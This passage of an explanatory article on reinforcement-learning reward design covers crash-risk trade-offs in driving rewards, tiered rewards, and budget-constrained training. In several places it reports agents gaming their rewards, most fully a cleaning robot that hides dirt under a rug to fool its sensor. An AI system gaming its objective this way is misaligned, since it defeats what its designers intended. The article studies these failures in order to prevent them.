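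| Urban driving in the CARLA simulator | 1,003 | 501 | 0 | None: driving always scores higher |
| Crossing an intersection | 0.8 | −10.1 | −1 | 16.5% |
| Driving through a crowd | −31.4 | −2,342 | −120 | 3.8% |

(For the crash in the crowd, the paper's appendix prints −515.71, but its formula gives −2,342, and only that figure leads to its published result.)

The CARLA reward gives 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts about 2 for a crash, so half a kilometre of progress easily outweighs the crash. The intersection reward is 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Without the time penalty, the tolerated collision risk would be 9.1%. With it, a car that stays parked until the 20-second limit loses a whole point, as much as the goal is worth, and this raises the tolerated risk to 16.5%. The same researchers allowed 60 seconds at intersections with blocked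 views. With the same reward and a crossing that still took four seconds, the tolerated risk there would be 35%.

To compare these figures with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted them into distance. At the indifference point, the car makes a certain number of successful trips for each crash, and the trip with the crash adds another half:

km per crash = (successful trips per crash + 0.5) × length of a trip.

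The intersection reward allows a crash every 0.11 km. The crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, allows one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 crash roughly once every 2,000 km, so even the strictest reward allows 2,000 times their crash rate. The estimate assumes that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, which implies about 75,000 km per crash for sober drivers of that age. The comparison is rough, since the human figures count only collisions reported to the police and the simulated tasks were short drives through difficult places, but those differences are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

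An indifference point does not predict how often a trained car will crash. Even under the CARLA reward, finishing the trip scores about twice as much as crashing halfway, so an agent that can drive safely has reason to do so. But the same weights also set the trade-off between careful and hasty driving. Under the intersection reward, saving one second adds 0.05, and crashing instead of succeeding lowers the reward by about 11. A manoeuvre that saves a second therefore raises the expected reward if it adds less than 0.45 percentage points to the crash risk, or about one crash in 220 crossings.

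A practical argument for low crash penalties is that high ones can stop an agent from learning to drive. To bring the crash risk that the CARLA reward accepts into line with a sober teenager's, a designer would need a crash penalty of about 75 million for one-kilometre trips. An agent that still crashes constantly would then learn, correctly, that it should not drive, and might never improve. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but attribute it to the training method. Designers could keep the true penalty in the final reward and either start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a low penalty and raise it as the driving improves.

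### Eight checks on a reward

Knox and colleagues turned their survey into eight checks for any reward. A reward that fails any of the first five is faulty, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

1. Separate outcomes from hints. A penalty for collisions measures an outcome, while a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane is a hint about how to drive well. Researchers call such hints *reward shaping*. Remove them, or use one of the methods proved to leave the best policies unchanged. Of the 19 publications, 13 included hints.
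2. Choose two trajectories that almost everyone would rank the same way, and check that their returns agree with that ranking.
3. Calculate the indifference point between a safe default and a gamble, and compare it with a risk that people accept.
4. Watch a trained agent for bad habits. Compare the return of a trajectory that contains the habit with that of the same trajectory without it. If the bad one scores higher, the reward has a loophole, as when an agent drives in circles to collect a bonus for progress again and again.
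5. List the outcomes that matter to the people affected, and look for any that the reward omits. All ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely lacked at least one, by their own admittedly subjective count.
6. Look for outcomes that the reward counts twice. A collision penalty and a charge for repairs both cover damage to the car.
7. Ask how the designer arrived at the numbers. If it was by adjusting them until the agent behaved well, the reward may suit only that agent and that amount of training.
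8. Write down the whole problem, including the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers did this thoroughly.

The second and third checks need no training and very little calculation, and they found faults in all nine rewards to which they could be applied. The fifth check takes more thought, because even an obvious measure can be wrong. For example, if progress is rewarded by the share of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second taxi for their own commutes.

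They also suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every outcome in money. Governments already do this for small risks of death, and the US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.6 million per life in 2020. If a trip is worth $20 and the reward counts only fatal crashes, the indifference point is a fatal risk of about one in 580,000. The designer must still decide whose losses to count and what the trip is worth, but other people can examine and dispute those figures more easily than a penalty of −10.

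### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the author teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then changed the weights or the terms until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) again found that research on driving gave too little attention to reward design.

Knox's later lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, lists trial and error, shaping and discounting among the causes of misaligned rewards. The driving survey left discounting out of its calculations, although nearly all the papers it covered used discounting in training. If the intersection reward's discount of 0.99 applies at every step, the tolerated crash risk falls from 16.5% to about 13%, mainly because the penalty for staying parked builds up late in the episode. A designer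 who adjusts the discount to help the agent learn therefore also changes how much crash risk the agent tolerates.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) observed 11 practitioners tuning reward weights for the simulated game Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must touch down between two flags. The reward has eight terms, and the researchers assumed that some choice of weights would express the task. An expert, one of the authors, had compared pairs of landings and marked the better one in each. Participants changed the weights as often as they liked, and after each change they saw the returns of both landings in every pair.

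Six of them also saw a score, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, for how well the returns matched the expert's choices. Without ties, it is the share of pairs on which the returns and the expert agree minus the share on which they disagree, so agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives 0.6. The score turns Knox's second check into a number that a designer can try to raise. The earlier study *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested it on the easier task of choosing between finished reward functions.

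Muslimani and colleagues then trained agents on each participant's final reward. The agents landed on the pad in an average of 63% of attempts when participants had the score and 20% when they didn't. The standard error for the five people without the score was 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one participant's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never worked. Participants with the score reported less workload, but they still made 44 adjustments to their weights, compared with about 50 without it. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The failures are more informative, because the participants had advanced degrees, used reinforcement learning in their work and could see which pairs their weights got wrong.

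Language models can now do much of this tuning. In a typical system, a model writes several reward functions in code, the system trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best reward function after reading the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods on simulated robots. Most of the rewards are again weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the coefficients, which probably explains why the gains soon shrink. The first draft matters a great deal. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button, and the resulting agents succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Of 30 sensible-sounding refinements that the researchers tested, only four clearly helped.

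Automation does not settle what counts as success. The systems measure their progress with a benchmark score or with another model's judgement of a video, and either can miss something that matters. Nine of the 67 policies for humanoid robots earned at least three-quarters of the benchmark's reward, but two of the researchers watched the trained robots and judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it once pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people rated the movement, but the force was measured, and applying the fifth check would have meant finding out whether the score included it.

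The designer also has to repeat this work. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* that a designer can reuse the reward for completing a task but needs a new reward for each new instruction about how to do it.

### Rewards in tiers

*Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) replaces some of this tuning with an inequality. It sorts states into obstacles, goals and background (everything else), and an episode effectively ends at an obstacle or a goal. Policy A is clearly better than policy B, or *dominates* it, if at every time step A is at least as likely to have reached a goal by then and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at least one of these probabilities differs between the two policies at some time step. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal.

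With one reward for each kind of state and a discount γ, the condition is

r(obstacle) < r / (1 − γ) < r(goal).

The middle term is the return from wandering in the background forever. Hitting an obstacle must be worse than that, and reaching a goal must be better. Zhou and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises such a reward is Pareto-optimal. Under the inequality, each step of delay lowers the return of an episode that ends at a goal and raises the return of one that ends at an obstacle. A policy that dominated the optimal one would reach goals sooner or more often, or obstacles later or less often, so it would have a higher return, which is a contradiction.

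Rewards that look reasonable can easily break the condition. On a small grid with a patch of lava and a discount of 0.9, Zhou and colleagues tried −1 for lava, −0.9 for background and 0 for the goal. These rewards are in the right order, but wandering forever gives a discounted total of −9, so an agent that expects a long walk does better to step into the lava. They also drew 1,000 random rewards with lava below background and background below the goal, and 90.5% of them led to dominated policies. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, but the result shows that putting rewards in the right order is not enough to rule out dominated policies.

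The discount factor also affects whether the condition holds. Suppose each background step carries a penalty of 0.1 and hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 2. With a discount factor of 0.9, wandering for ever has a total discounted penalty of 1, so the condition holds. With 0.99, the total is 10, and the agent does better by hitting an obstacle to end the wandering.

A designer can check the inequality without knowing how the environment behaves, and the same three numbers work in every environment with the same discount. This does not contradict the proof by Abel and colleagues that some tasks need different rewards in different environments, because Zhou and colleagues accept any policy that is not dominated.

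In an environment with chance, the ordering leaves the main choice open. Zhou and colleagues ask whether a 5% higher chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle, and the answer depends on the weights, not on their ordering. If background steps earn 0 and the goal earns 1, every obstacle penalty above zero satisfies the inequality. Timing aside, the agent takes the gamble if the penalty is below 0.625 and refuses it if the penalty is higher. The chance of success at which the agent is indifferent between trying for the goal and staying put can likewise be almost anything between 0 and 100%. None of the four routes across the slippery floor dominates another, so the guarantee doesn't favour any of them, and staying at the door is as acceptable as any.

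The scheme extends to more than three tiers, so a designer can mark intermediate stages such as picking up a key. All rewards are then zero or negative, and each tier's penalty must be more than 1/(1 − γ) times that of the tier above. In tests on grid worlds, agents generally learned faster with these rewards than with a plain penalty per step. But the penalties grow exponentially with the number of tiers, so when Zhou and colleagues scaled them to between −1 and 0 for training neural networks, the rewards for the better tiers came so close to zero that the agent could hardly tell them apart. In one maze of four rooms, five tiers worked best, and adding more made learning worse.

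### A proximity penalty on a robot arm

Weihing and Eivazi (2026), in *Learning Reach-Avoid Task with Reinforcement Learning*, use a typical hand-built penalty. A simulated robot arm has five seconds to bring its tip to a target without hitting itself or a spherical obstacle. The reward increases as the tip approaches the target. A second term penalises each segment of the arm that comes too close to the obstacle:

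penalty = w · Σ max(0, 1 − d / τ), summed over the segments.

Here *d* is a segment's distance from the obstacle, τ is the distance at which the penalty starts, and *w* is the penalty's weight. If τ were 10 cm, a segment 4 cm away would add a penalty of 0.6*w* at every step, and one more than 10 cm away would add none. The penalty warns the agent before it hits anything, but it also applies to near misses that do no harm, so it is a hint in the sense of the first check. The paper gives no values for *w* or τ, so it is impossible to calculate how much risk the reward allows.

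Weihing and Eivazi used an obstacle of 10 cm radius to test two kinds of agent, one trained without obstacles and one trained with them.

| Outcome | Trained without obstacles | Trained with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target without a collision | 75.8% | 82.6% |
| Hit the obstacle | 21.3% | 4.1% |
| Hit itself | 1.9% | 4.3% |
| Hit nothing but never reached the target | 1.0% | 9.0% |

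The last row follows from the other three. Obstacle collisions fell by 17 percentage points, but fewer than half of the episodes that no longer ended in an obstacle collision became successes. In the rest, the arm hit itself or failed to arrive. The gain in success is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports success rates of 86.6% for an agent trained without obstacles and 86.8% for its best agent trained with them.

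The experiment also doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the second agent had practised with obstacles, could observe where they were, and lost all future reward when it hit one. Observation alone had a large effect, with collisions falling from 8% to 4.5% when the agent also received each segment's distance from the obstacle. Measuring the penalty's effect would require training the same agent with *w* set to zero.

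In the version of the task without obstacles, Weihing and Eivazi penalised acceleration to make the arm move more smoothly. A weight of 0.0001 reduced acceleration by up to 12%, though it slowed early learning. With a larger weight, the agent learned to crash at once, because a collision ended the episode and stopped the penalties. The inequality of Zhou and colleagues describes this mistake. A collision carried no penalty of its own, so crashing was better than carrying on once the penalty for an ordinary step exceeded its reward.

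The trade-off also depends on training conditions outside the reward. When Weihing and Eivazi trained agents on obstacles from 2.5 to 30 cm in radius, the obstacle collision rate stayed close to 4%, while success fell from 88% to 78% as the obstacles grew. They then tested all the agents on the 10 cm obstacle. Those trained on the smallest obstacles hit it in 6.6% of episodes, and those trained on the largest in 3.3%. The agents trained on the largest obstacles also seemed to reach the target less often, 80% of the time against 84%, though that difference is within the variation between training runs. Training on larger obstacles thus had the effect one would expect from a heavier collision penalty. A designer who wants a particular collision rate has to adjust the weights and training conditions together until the measured rate matches it, or specify the rate directly as a budget.

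## Cap the harm: a separate cost with a budget

A designer who knows how much harm is acceptable can state that limit and let the training algorithm find the weight. The robot's designer might, for example, allow it to enter the puddle on at most 20% of crossings and train it to dock as often as it can within that limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons to prefer such a budget to a fixed penalty. Designers can't tell before training how safe a given penalty will make the agent, and a fixed penalty doesn't limit the harm the agent does while it is learning.

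### The constrained problem

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a reward function, one or more cost functions, and a budget for each cost. With one cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ k,

where J_R(π) is the policy's expected total reward, J_C(π) is its expected total cost and k is the budget. A policy that meets every budget is *feasible*, and only feasible policies compete on reward.

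On the slippery floor, a budget of 0.20 rules out always taking the direct route. If the robot may choose at random, the best policy within the budget is the earlier mixture, which takes the direct route 47% of the time and the detour otherwise. No single reward can pick out this mixture, so an algorithm has to find it some other way.

### Adjusting the weight during training

The standard method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, moves the cost into a weighted sum:

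L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − k).

The penalty weight λ, known as the *multiplier*, can't be negative. The algorithm repeats two steps.

1. Hold λ fixed and train the agent on the reward R − λC.
2. Measure the agent's cost and replace λ with max(0, λ + η · (J_C − k)), where η is a step size.

The weight therefore rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under. The table shows the method applied to the four routes, with a starting weight of 1 and a step size of 1. The direct route scores highest up to a weight of about 1.45, and the detour scores highest above that.

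| Round | Weight | Best route | Chance of puddle | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Direct | 40% | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.20 | Direct | 40% | +0.20 |
| 3 | 1.40 | Direct | 40% | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1.60 | Detour | 2% | −0.18 |
| 5 | 1.42 | Direct | 40% | +0.20 |
| 6 | 1.62 | Detour | 2% | −0.18 |
| 7 | 1.44 | Direct | 40% | +0.20 |
| 8 | 1.64 | Detour | 2% | −0.18 |

From the third round on, the weights repeat every 19 rounds, and the robot takes the direct route in nine of them and the detour in ten. Averaged over those 19 rounds, it enters the puddle 20% of the time and docks 66% of the time, exactly as the best mixture does. But each round's policy uses only one route, so a designer who stops after round 7 gets a robot that enters the puddle twice as often as the budget allows, and one who stops after round 8 gets a robot that docks only 40% of the time. A smaller step size keeps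 the weight closer to 1.45, but the policy still switches between the two routes.

### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The achievable visitation frequencies form a shape whose corners are deterministic policies. A budget cuts off part of that shape, and the best remaining point often lies where the cut crosses an edge between two of the original corners. Points on that edge are mixtures of the two deterministic policies at its ends.

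*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with an agent that patrols three rooms in a row. From the middle room it must go left or right, and from a side room it can stay or return to the middle. It must spend at least a third of its time in each side room and as much of the rest as possible in the middle. It can achieve this by tossing a fair coin at every choice, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each room.

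No fixed weights will make the agent do so. Suppose it earns 1 in the middle room and a separate weight in each side room. If both weights are below 1, it returns to the middle whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for the side rooms. If one side room has the higher weight and that weight is above 1, the agent goes to that room and stays there. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

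The agent needs the coin only because it has no memory. An agent that remembers where it has been can also spend a third of its time in each room by repeating the sequence middle, left, left, middle, right, right.

A budget can also make the best action depend on where episodes tend to start. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, contrast this with ordinary rewards, for which one policy is best from every starting state. Suppose half of the robot's crossings start at a second door, with a dry route to the dock. The robot can then take the direct route on every crossing from the first door and stay within budget, because it enters the puddle on only 20% of crossings overall. If the second door closes, the robot has to take a detour on some crossings, even though nothing near the first door has changed.

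### Carrying the multiplier as part of the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the swings. They add the multiplier to the state, so the policy chooses an action based on both the situation and the current weight. During training, the agent learns a good policy for each of many different weights. Once in use, it keeps updating the weight based on what happens. The weight rises after too many wet crossings, so the robot takes the detour, and falls after a run of dry ones, so the robot goes direct again.

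The multiplier is a memory of the total overspend so far, scaled by the step size and kept from falling below zero. The robot's record of a single crossing could not express a budget on the average cost, but the multiplier covers many crossings.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the long-run average meets every requirement. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far a single step can be from a requirement. The proof assumes that some policy meets all the requirements by some margin. In a simulation, they told an agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, the agent met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

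The guarantee is of little use for the first few crossings. With an initial weight of 0, the robot would go direct for eight rounds before its first detour if the step size were 1, and for more than 700 if it were 0.01. A small step brings the reward closer to the best possible but lets the early excess last longer. Starting with a high weight would avoid this but cause some unnecessary detours.

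The agent could instead pick at random from the policies that training produced. This works for four routes, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider it impractical for large neural networks, because averaging the networks' parameters does not average their behaviour and the designer would have to store every version. Many algorithms also save time by improving the policy only slightly between changes of weight, so the policy lags behind the weight. In the three-room example, one such algorithm needed about 8,000 more practice runs to change its behaviour after the weight crossed the critical value.

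### Safety Gym

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs. Ray and colleagues used it to compare training with and without a budget. A simple driving robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged walker each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box. Each combination had one version with some hazards and one with many, for a total of 18 tasks. Every episode had a new layout and lasted 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe interaction, such as entering a danger zone or hitting a moving object, added 1 to the cost. The budget was 25 per episode, or 2.5% of the steps.

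Ray and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO, on the reward alone and again with a multiplier. They also tested constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which calculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update. The table gives averages over the 18 tasks, with three training runs per task, as percentages of PPO's results.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost above budget | Cost during training |
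|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, reward only | 109% | 113% | 100% |
| PPO with multiplier | 24% | 3% | 25% |
| TRPO with multiplier | 33% | 2% | 27% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% | 65% |

The multiplier removed at least 97% of the excess cost, but the two algorithms lost 70% and 76% of the return they had earned without a budget. Some of this loss is unavoidable if the quickest way to a goal leads through hazards. We can't tell how much from the experiment, because nobody knows the highest return that the budget permits. The walker's results suggest that training also caused some of the loss. The walker learned to walk well without a budget, but with one it earned at most 5% of PPO's return. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to stay within budget to approximation errors, and they call for better algorithms for these tasks.

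The last column matters if a robot learns in the real world. The multiplier cut the harm during training to about a quarter, but could not prevent it. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms of this type store no past experience, so they must keep having accidents to learn from them.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a unified benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, and *CRAX* (2026) offers a faster one. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) adds constraints to a newer training algorithm.

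### Game characters with a rate for each preference

Budgets can also specify an agent's style of behaviour. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, wanted video game characters to follow several rules on the way to a goal. They first tried ordinary penalties, with seven weights per rule, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward. When the only rule was to look at a marker 90% of the time, characters obeyed it at all seven weights, and many also navigated well. When they added a rule to stay out of lava 99% of the time, only 2 of the 49 combinations of weights gave good results. When they added a third rule, against running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations did.

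Roy and colleagues then gave each rule its own cost, which is 1 on every step where the character breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. The average cost per step is the fraction of steps on which the character breaks the rule, so the designer can write the budget as a percentage. Their main experiment used five rules, and they later added a requirement to reach the goal.

| Behaviour | Limit |
|---|---|
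| Looking away from the marker | At most 10% of steps |
| Being off the ground | At most 40% of steps |
| Standing in lava | At most 1% of steps |
| Exceeding the speed limit | At most 1% of steps |
| Having too little energy | At most 1% of steps |
| Reaching the goal | At least 99% of episodes |

With only one rule to follow, whichever of the five it was, the character learned to obey it and still reach the goal. With all five rules at once, it obeyed them but failed the task entirely. It had settled on a trivial behaviour that broke no rule, and almost any change would have broken one.

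The sixth requirement solved this. While the character was failing to reach the goal, the multiplier for success grew until breaking other rules for a time was worthwhile. The character learned even faster when Roy and colleagues also applied this multiplier to the main reward, which included small bonuses for getting closer to the goal. It then reached the goal and met all five limits. The method also worked in a much larger world with buildings and mountains, where Roy and colleagues used four rules, required 80% success and trained for up to 50 million steps.

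The comparison with penalties is not quite even, because each run in the weight search lasted 3 million steps, while the characters with five rules trained for 10 million. A finer search might also have found weights that work. But each new rule multiplies the number of weight combinations by seven, while a budget adds only one number, which a designer can understand.

Even so, a percentage of steps can be misleading. A character that spends 2 of its 100 steps in lava has a rate of 2%. If it then spends another 100 steps on safe ground, the rate falls to 1%, although it has still spent 2 steps in lava.

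### A robot that hides dirt

A cost can also compensate for faults in the reward. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot was meant to carry the dirt to a bin, one load at a time. Its reward came from a cheap sensor that counted the cells that did not look dirty, so the robot could earn just as much by covering dirt with a rug. The robot trained on this reward covered two patches of dirt and delivered none to the bin.

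Osei then added a cost of 1 for covering dirt and a cost of 1 for ending the episode with dirt still on board. The new robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four loads. Its final sensor reading was 23, the same as before.

Osei proves that in this little world

gain in sensor reading = loads delivered + cost.

Every patch of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view adds 1 to the left side and 1 to the right, where it counts as a delivery if it reaches the bin and as a cost if it ends up under a rug or still on board. The totals were 2 = 0 + 2 for the first robot and 3 = 2 + 1 for the second. If a hard limit stopped the cost from exceeding K, deliveries could fall short of the gain in the sensor reading by at most K. With K = 0, the robot could raise the reading only by delivering dirt.

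The experiment used a fixed penalty weight of 2, so it tested a weighted sum and not a budget. The second robot also trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the first, and half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the first robot never saw. These differences may have contributed as much to the improvement as the cost did. Both robots worked on a single layout.

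The second robot's cost of 1 also conflicts with Osei's statement that it no longer abandoned dirt. Since it covered nothing, it must have ended the episode still carrying a load. The discount may have contributed, because at 0.95 per step, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps after the robot picks up dirt is worth less than the 1 it earned for the pickup.

Osei knew both ways of cheating before writing the cost. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem, since a designer who can write a faulty reward can also write a faulty cost. They reply that people can also teach an agent its costs by example, and they expect costs to be easier to reuse than rewards. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Reuse is plausible for costs that cover physical harm, but Osei's cost for rugs would not stop a robot from pushing dirt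 under the sofa.

### Choosing the number and reading its price

A budget is easiest to set when a limit already exists, such as a permitted accident rate. Otherwise the designer has to choose one. The Safety Gym benchmark, for example, supplies the costs but leaves users to set the budget. Roy and colleagues mention researchers who first trained an agent without constraints to find out what range of costs was realistic.

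The final multiplier helps a designer judge the budget. On the slippery floor it settles around 1.45, which means raising the puddle budget by one percentage point would raise docking by about 1.45 points. A designer who finds that trade worthwhile has reason to loosen the budget. Below a budget of 2%, the multiplier jumps to 20. With a budget of 1%, the robot has to stay at the door half the time and take the detour otherwise, so it docks on only 20% of crossings, compared with 40% under a budget of 2%.

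### Rare disasters and unused budget

In Safety Gym, an agent has an average cost of 25 if it spends 25 steps in hazards in every episode. A second agent has the same average if it spends all 1,000 steps there in one episode out of 40 and none in the others. Ray and colleagues list stricter kinds of limit. A designer can cap the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, or cap the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst 5% of episodes, that average is 25 for the first agent and 500 for the second. A designer can also set a separate limit for each state.

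To keep every episode within budget, the agent needs to track its running cost. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that adds this cost to the state and makes the reward minus infinity once the agent exceeds the budget, aiming for a policy that practically never does so. Tracking the running cost may not be enough by itself. In the grid world of *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), the agent performed well while staying within its limit only when it had both the running cost and a penalty. In a driving task, an agent given only the running cost was safe but overcautious.

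Once the agent is within budget, it gains nothing from being safer. If two policies dock equally often and one enters the puddle on 19% of crossings and the other on 1%, they count as equally good under a budget of 20%. Ray and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they think most safety requirements have a point beyond which further reductions no longer matter. This is true of the load on a bridge, but every injury avoided is worth something. When Ray and colleagues compare two agents that are within budget and earn the same return, they still prefer the one that caused less cost during training. A designer who shares that preference can keep a small penalty in the reward alongside the budget.

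### When no policy meets the budget

If the puddle stretches from wall to wall, the robot can satisfy a budget of 20% only by crossing one time in five and otherwise staying at the door. If it starts each episode in the water, no policy can meet the budget, so the constrained problem has no solution. It also does not rank a robot that gets out of the water quickly above one that stays there.

The Lagrangian method still produces some behaviour in this case. The multiplier keeps rising, so an ideal learner would end up minimising the cost and ignoring the goal, but real training can break down before then. Roy and colleagues told an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced this with a feasible rule after 7.5 million steps. The multiplier grew so large that the agent's estimates of future reward diverged and its performance collapsed. Training stayed stable when they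 rescaled the weights on the rules and the main reward so that they always added up to 1.

The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also doesn't cover a budget of exactly zero. No policy can stay below that budget, because a count of harm can't be negative.

### Do constraints always put avoidance first?

Li and Zitnik object that constrained methods "imply an inherent prioritization of avoidance over goal-reaching", which not every task calls for. Avoidance does take priority while the agent is over budget, since no amount of docking makes up for a puddle rate of 21% when the limit is 20%. Within the budget, docking takes priority, and even the slightest gain justifies any extra risk that stays within the limit. How much docking the agent gives up therefore depends on the size of the budget.

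| Puddle budget | Best policy | Chance of docking |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Stay at the door | 0% |
| 2% | Detour | 40% |
| 10% | Direct 21% of the time, otherwise detour | 52% |
| 20% | Direct 47% of the time, otherwise detour | 66% |
| 30% | Direct 74% of the time, otherwise detour | 81% |
| 40% or more | Direct | 95% |

The designer can also set a minimum for the goal and minimise the harm. If the robot must dock at least 60% of the time and should otherwise enter the puddle as little as possible, it takes the direct route 36% of the time and gets wet on 16% of crossings. Roy and colleagues similarly made success a requirement, which gave the goal the same status as the rules.

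Li and Zitnik's results show that avoidance can have little priority in practice. One of the methods they compared, AM-Lag, uses a multiplier to control the cost, and they retrained it for each size of the box that a robot arm had to avoid. As the box grew from 0.16 to 0.24 in width, the share of steps the arm spent inside it rose from 1% to 46%, while the arm still reached its goal in 94% to 96% of episodes. A method that put avoidance first would have reached the goal less often. The multiplier may have failed to enforce the limit, so this is evidence about one algorithm and not about constrained problems in general.

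Their objection is strongest when the hazard is unavoidable, because no policy can then meet a tight budget and the goal no longer has any effect. It also applies to very small budgets. Shakerinava and colleagues compare two paths to a target, a short one through an unsafe area and a longer one around it. Any positive budget can allow some time in the unsafe area, but a budget of zero requires the longer path, just as a strict ranking with safety first would.

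## Put one aim first: ranked objectives and reaching the goal before any hazard

A budget limits how much harm an agent may cause. A designer who thinks that no amount of docking makes up for a wet robot would rather rank staying dry above docking and use docking only to break ties. Such a ranking is called *lexicographic*, after the way a dictionary orders words. Another designer might combine the aims into a single demand, such as reaching the dock before touching any water. A single reward can express this joint demand but not the ranking, although the two sound similar.

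### An outcome that no gain can outweigh

A strict ranking violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. Let A be docking in one minute, B docking in two minutes, and C an accident that kills someone. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B, so some chance of a death, perhaps one in a billion, must be worth accepting to save a minute. People who drive to a shop they could walk to seem to accept trades of this kind, but a designer may refuse to let a machine make them. If the accident is infinitely bad, a gamble with any chance of it is worse than B, and a gamble with no chance of it is just A, which is better than B. No gamble is therefore as good as B.

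Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences without continuity still have expected utilities if they satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. The utility is then a list of numbers, and the first number that differs decides the comparison. Hausner's theorem doesn't fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues show when two numbers are enough. Under their *Safety First* axiom, one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every lottery without it. If preferences among the safe outcomes still obey continuity, each safe outcome gets the utility (0, u) and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0).

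For a lottery, the first number is then minus the probability of disaster, and the second number is the average utility, with disasters counted as zero. For example, a 90% chance of a safe outcome worth 10 has utility (−0.1, 9), and a 91% chance of one worth 1 has utility (−0.09, 0.91). The agent prefers the second lottery because −0.09 is greater than −0.1.

To turn this into a reward, Shakerinava and colleagues assume that past events do not change preferences about the future. The utility of an ordinary step *e* followed by a continuation *h* is then

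u₁(e, h) = u₁(h)

u₂(e, h) = (1 + u₁(h)) · r(e) + γ(e) · u₂(h),

where r(e) is the step's reward and γ(e) its discount factor. The factor 1 + u₁(h) is the probability that the continuation is safe. Suppose a step earns 3, and what follows brings disaster with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns 10. Without discounting, the second number is 0.9 × 3 + 9 = 11.7, whereas an ordinary sum of rewards would give 12. The difference arises because a disaster wipes out what the agent earned before it. All disasters are equally bad under the axiom, so a profitable morning cannot soften one in the afternoon.

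Their planning example gives an agent four steps on a small map. Leaving a green, red or blue state brings disaster with probability 0.1, and grey states pay rewards. From the green state, the agent should go left, which is safer, even though the high rewards are on the right. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it should go right to collect more reward. The agent therefore has to track both the probability of safety and the expected reward for each state.

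### What a ranking keeps and what it gives up

With budgets, the best policy may have to choose actions at random, and the best action can depend on where episodes tend to start. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that rankings avoid both problems. Some deterministic policy is best from every starting state, and the agent can find it by taking the action with the best list of values in each state, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. They attribute the difference to budgets violating the independence axiom, which rankings satisfy.

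The proof assumes a discount factor below 1 for every number in the list, but the recursion above leaves the probability of disaster undiscounted. A designer who wants to rely on the theorem has to discount disasters too, which makes a late disaster count for less than an early one. If the number of steps is fixed, as in the planning example, the agent can instead work backwards from the last step.

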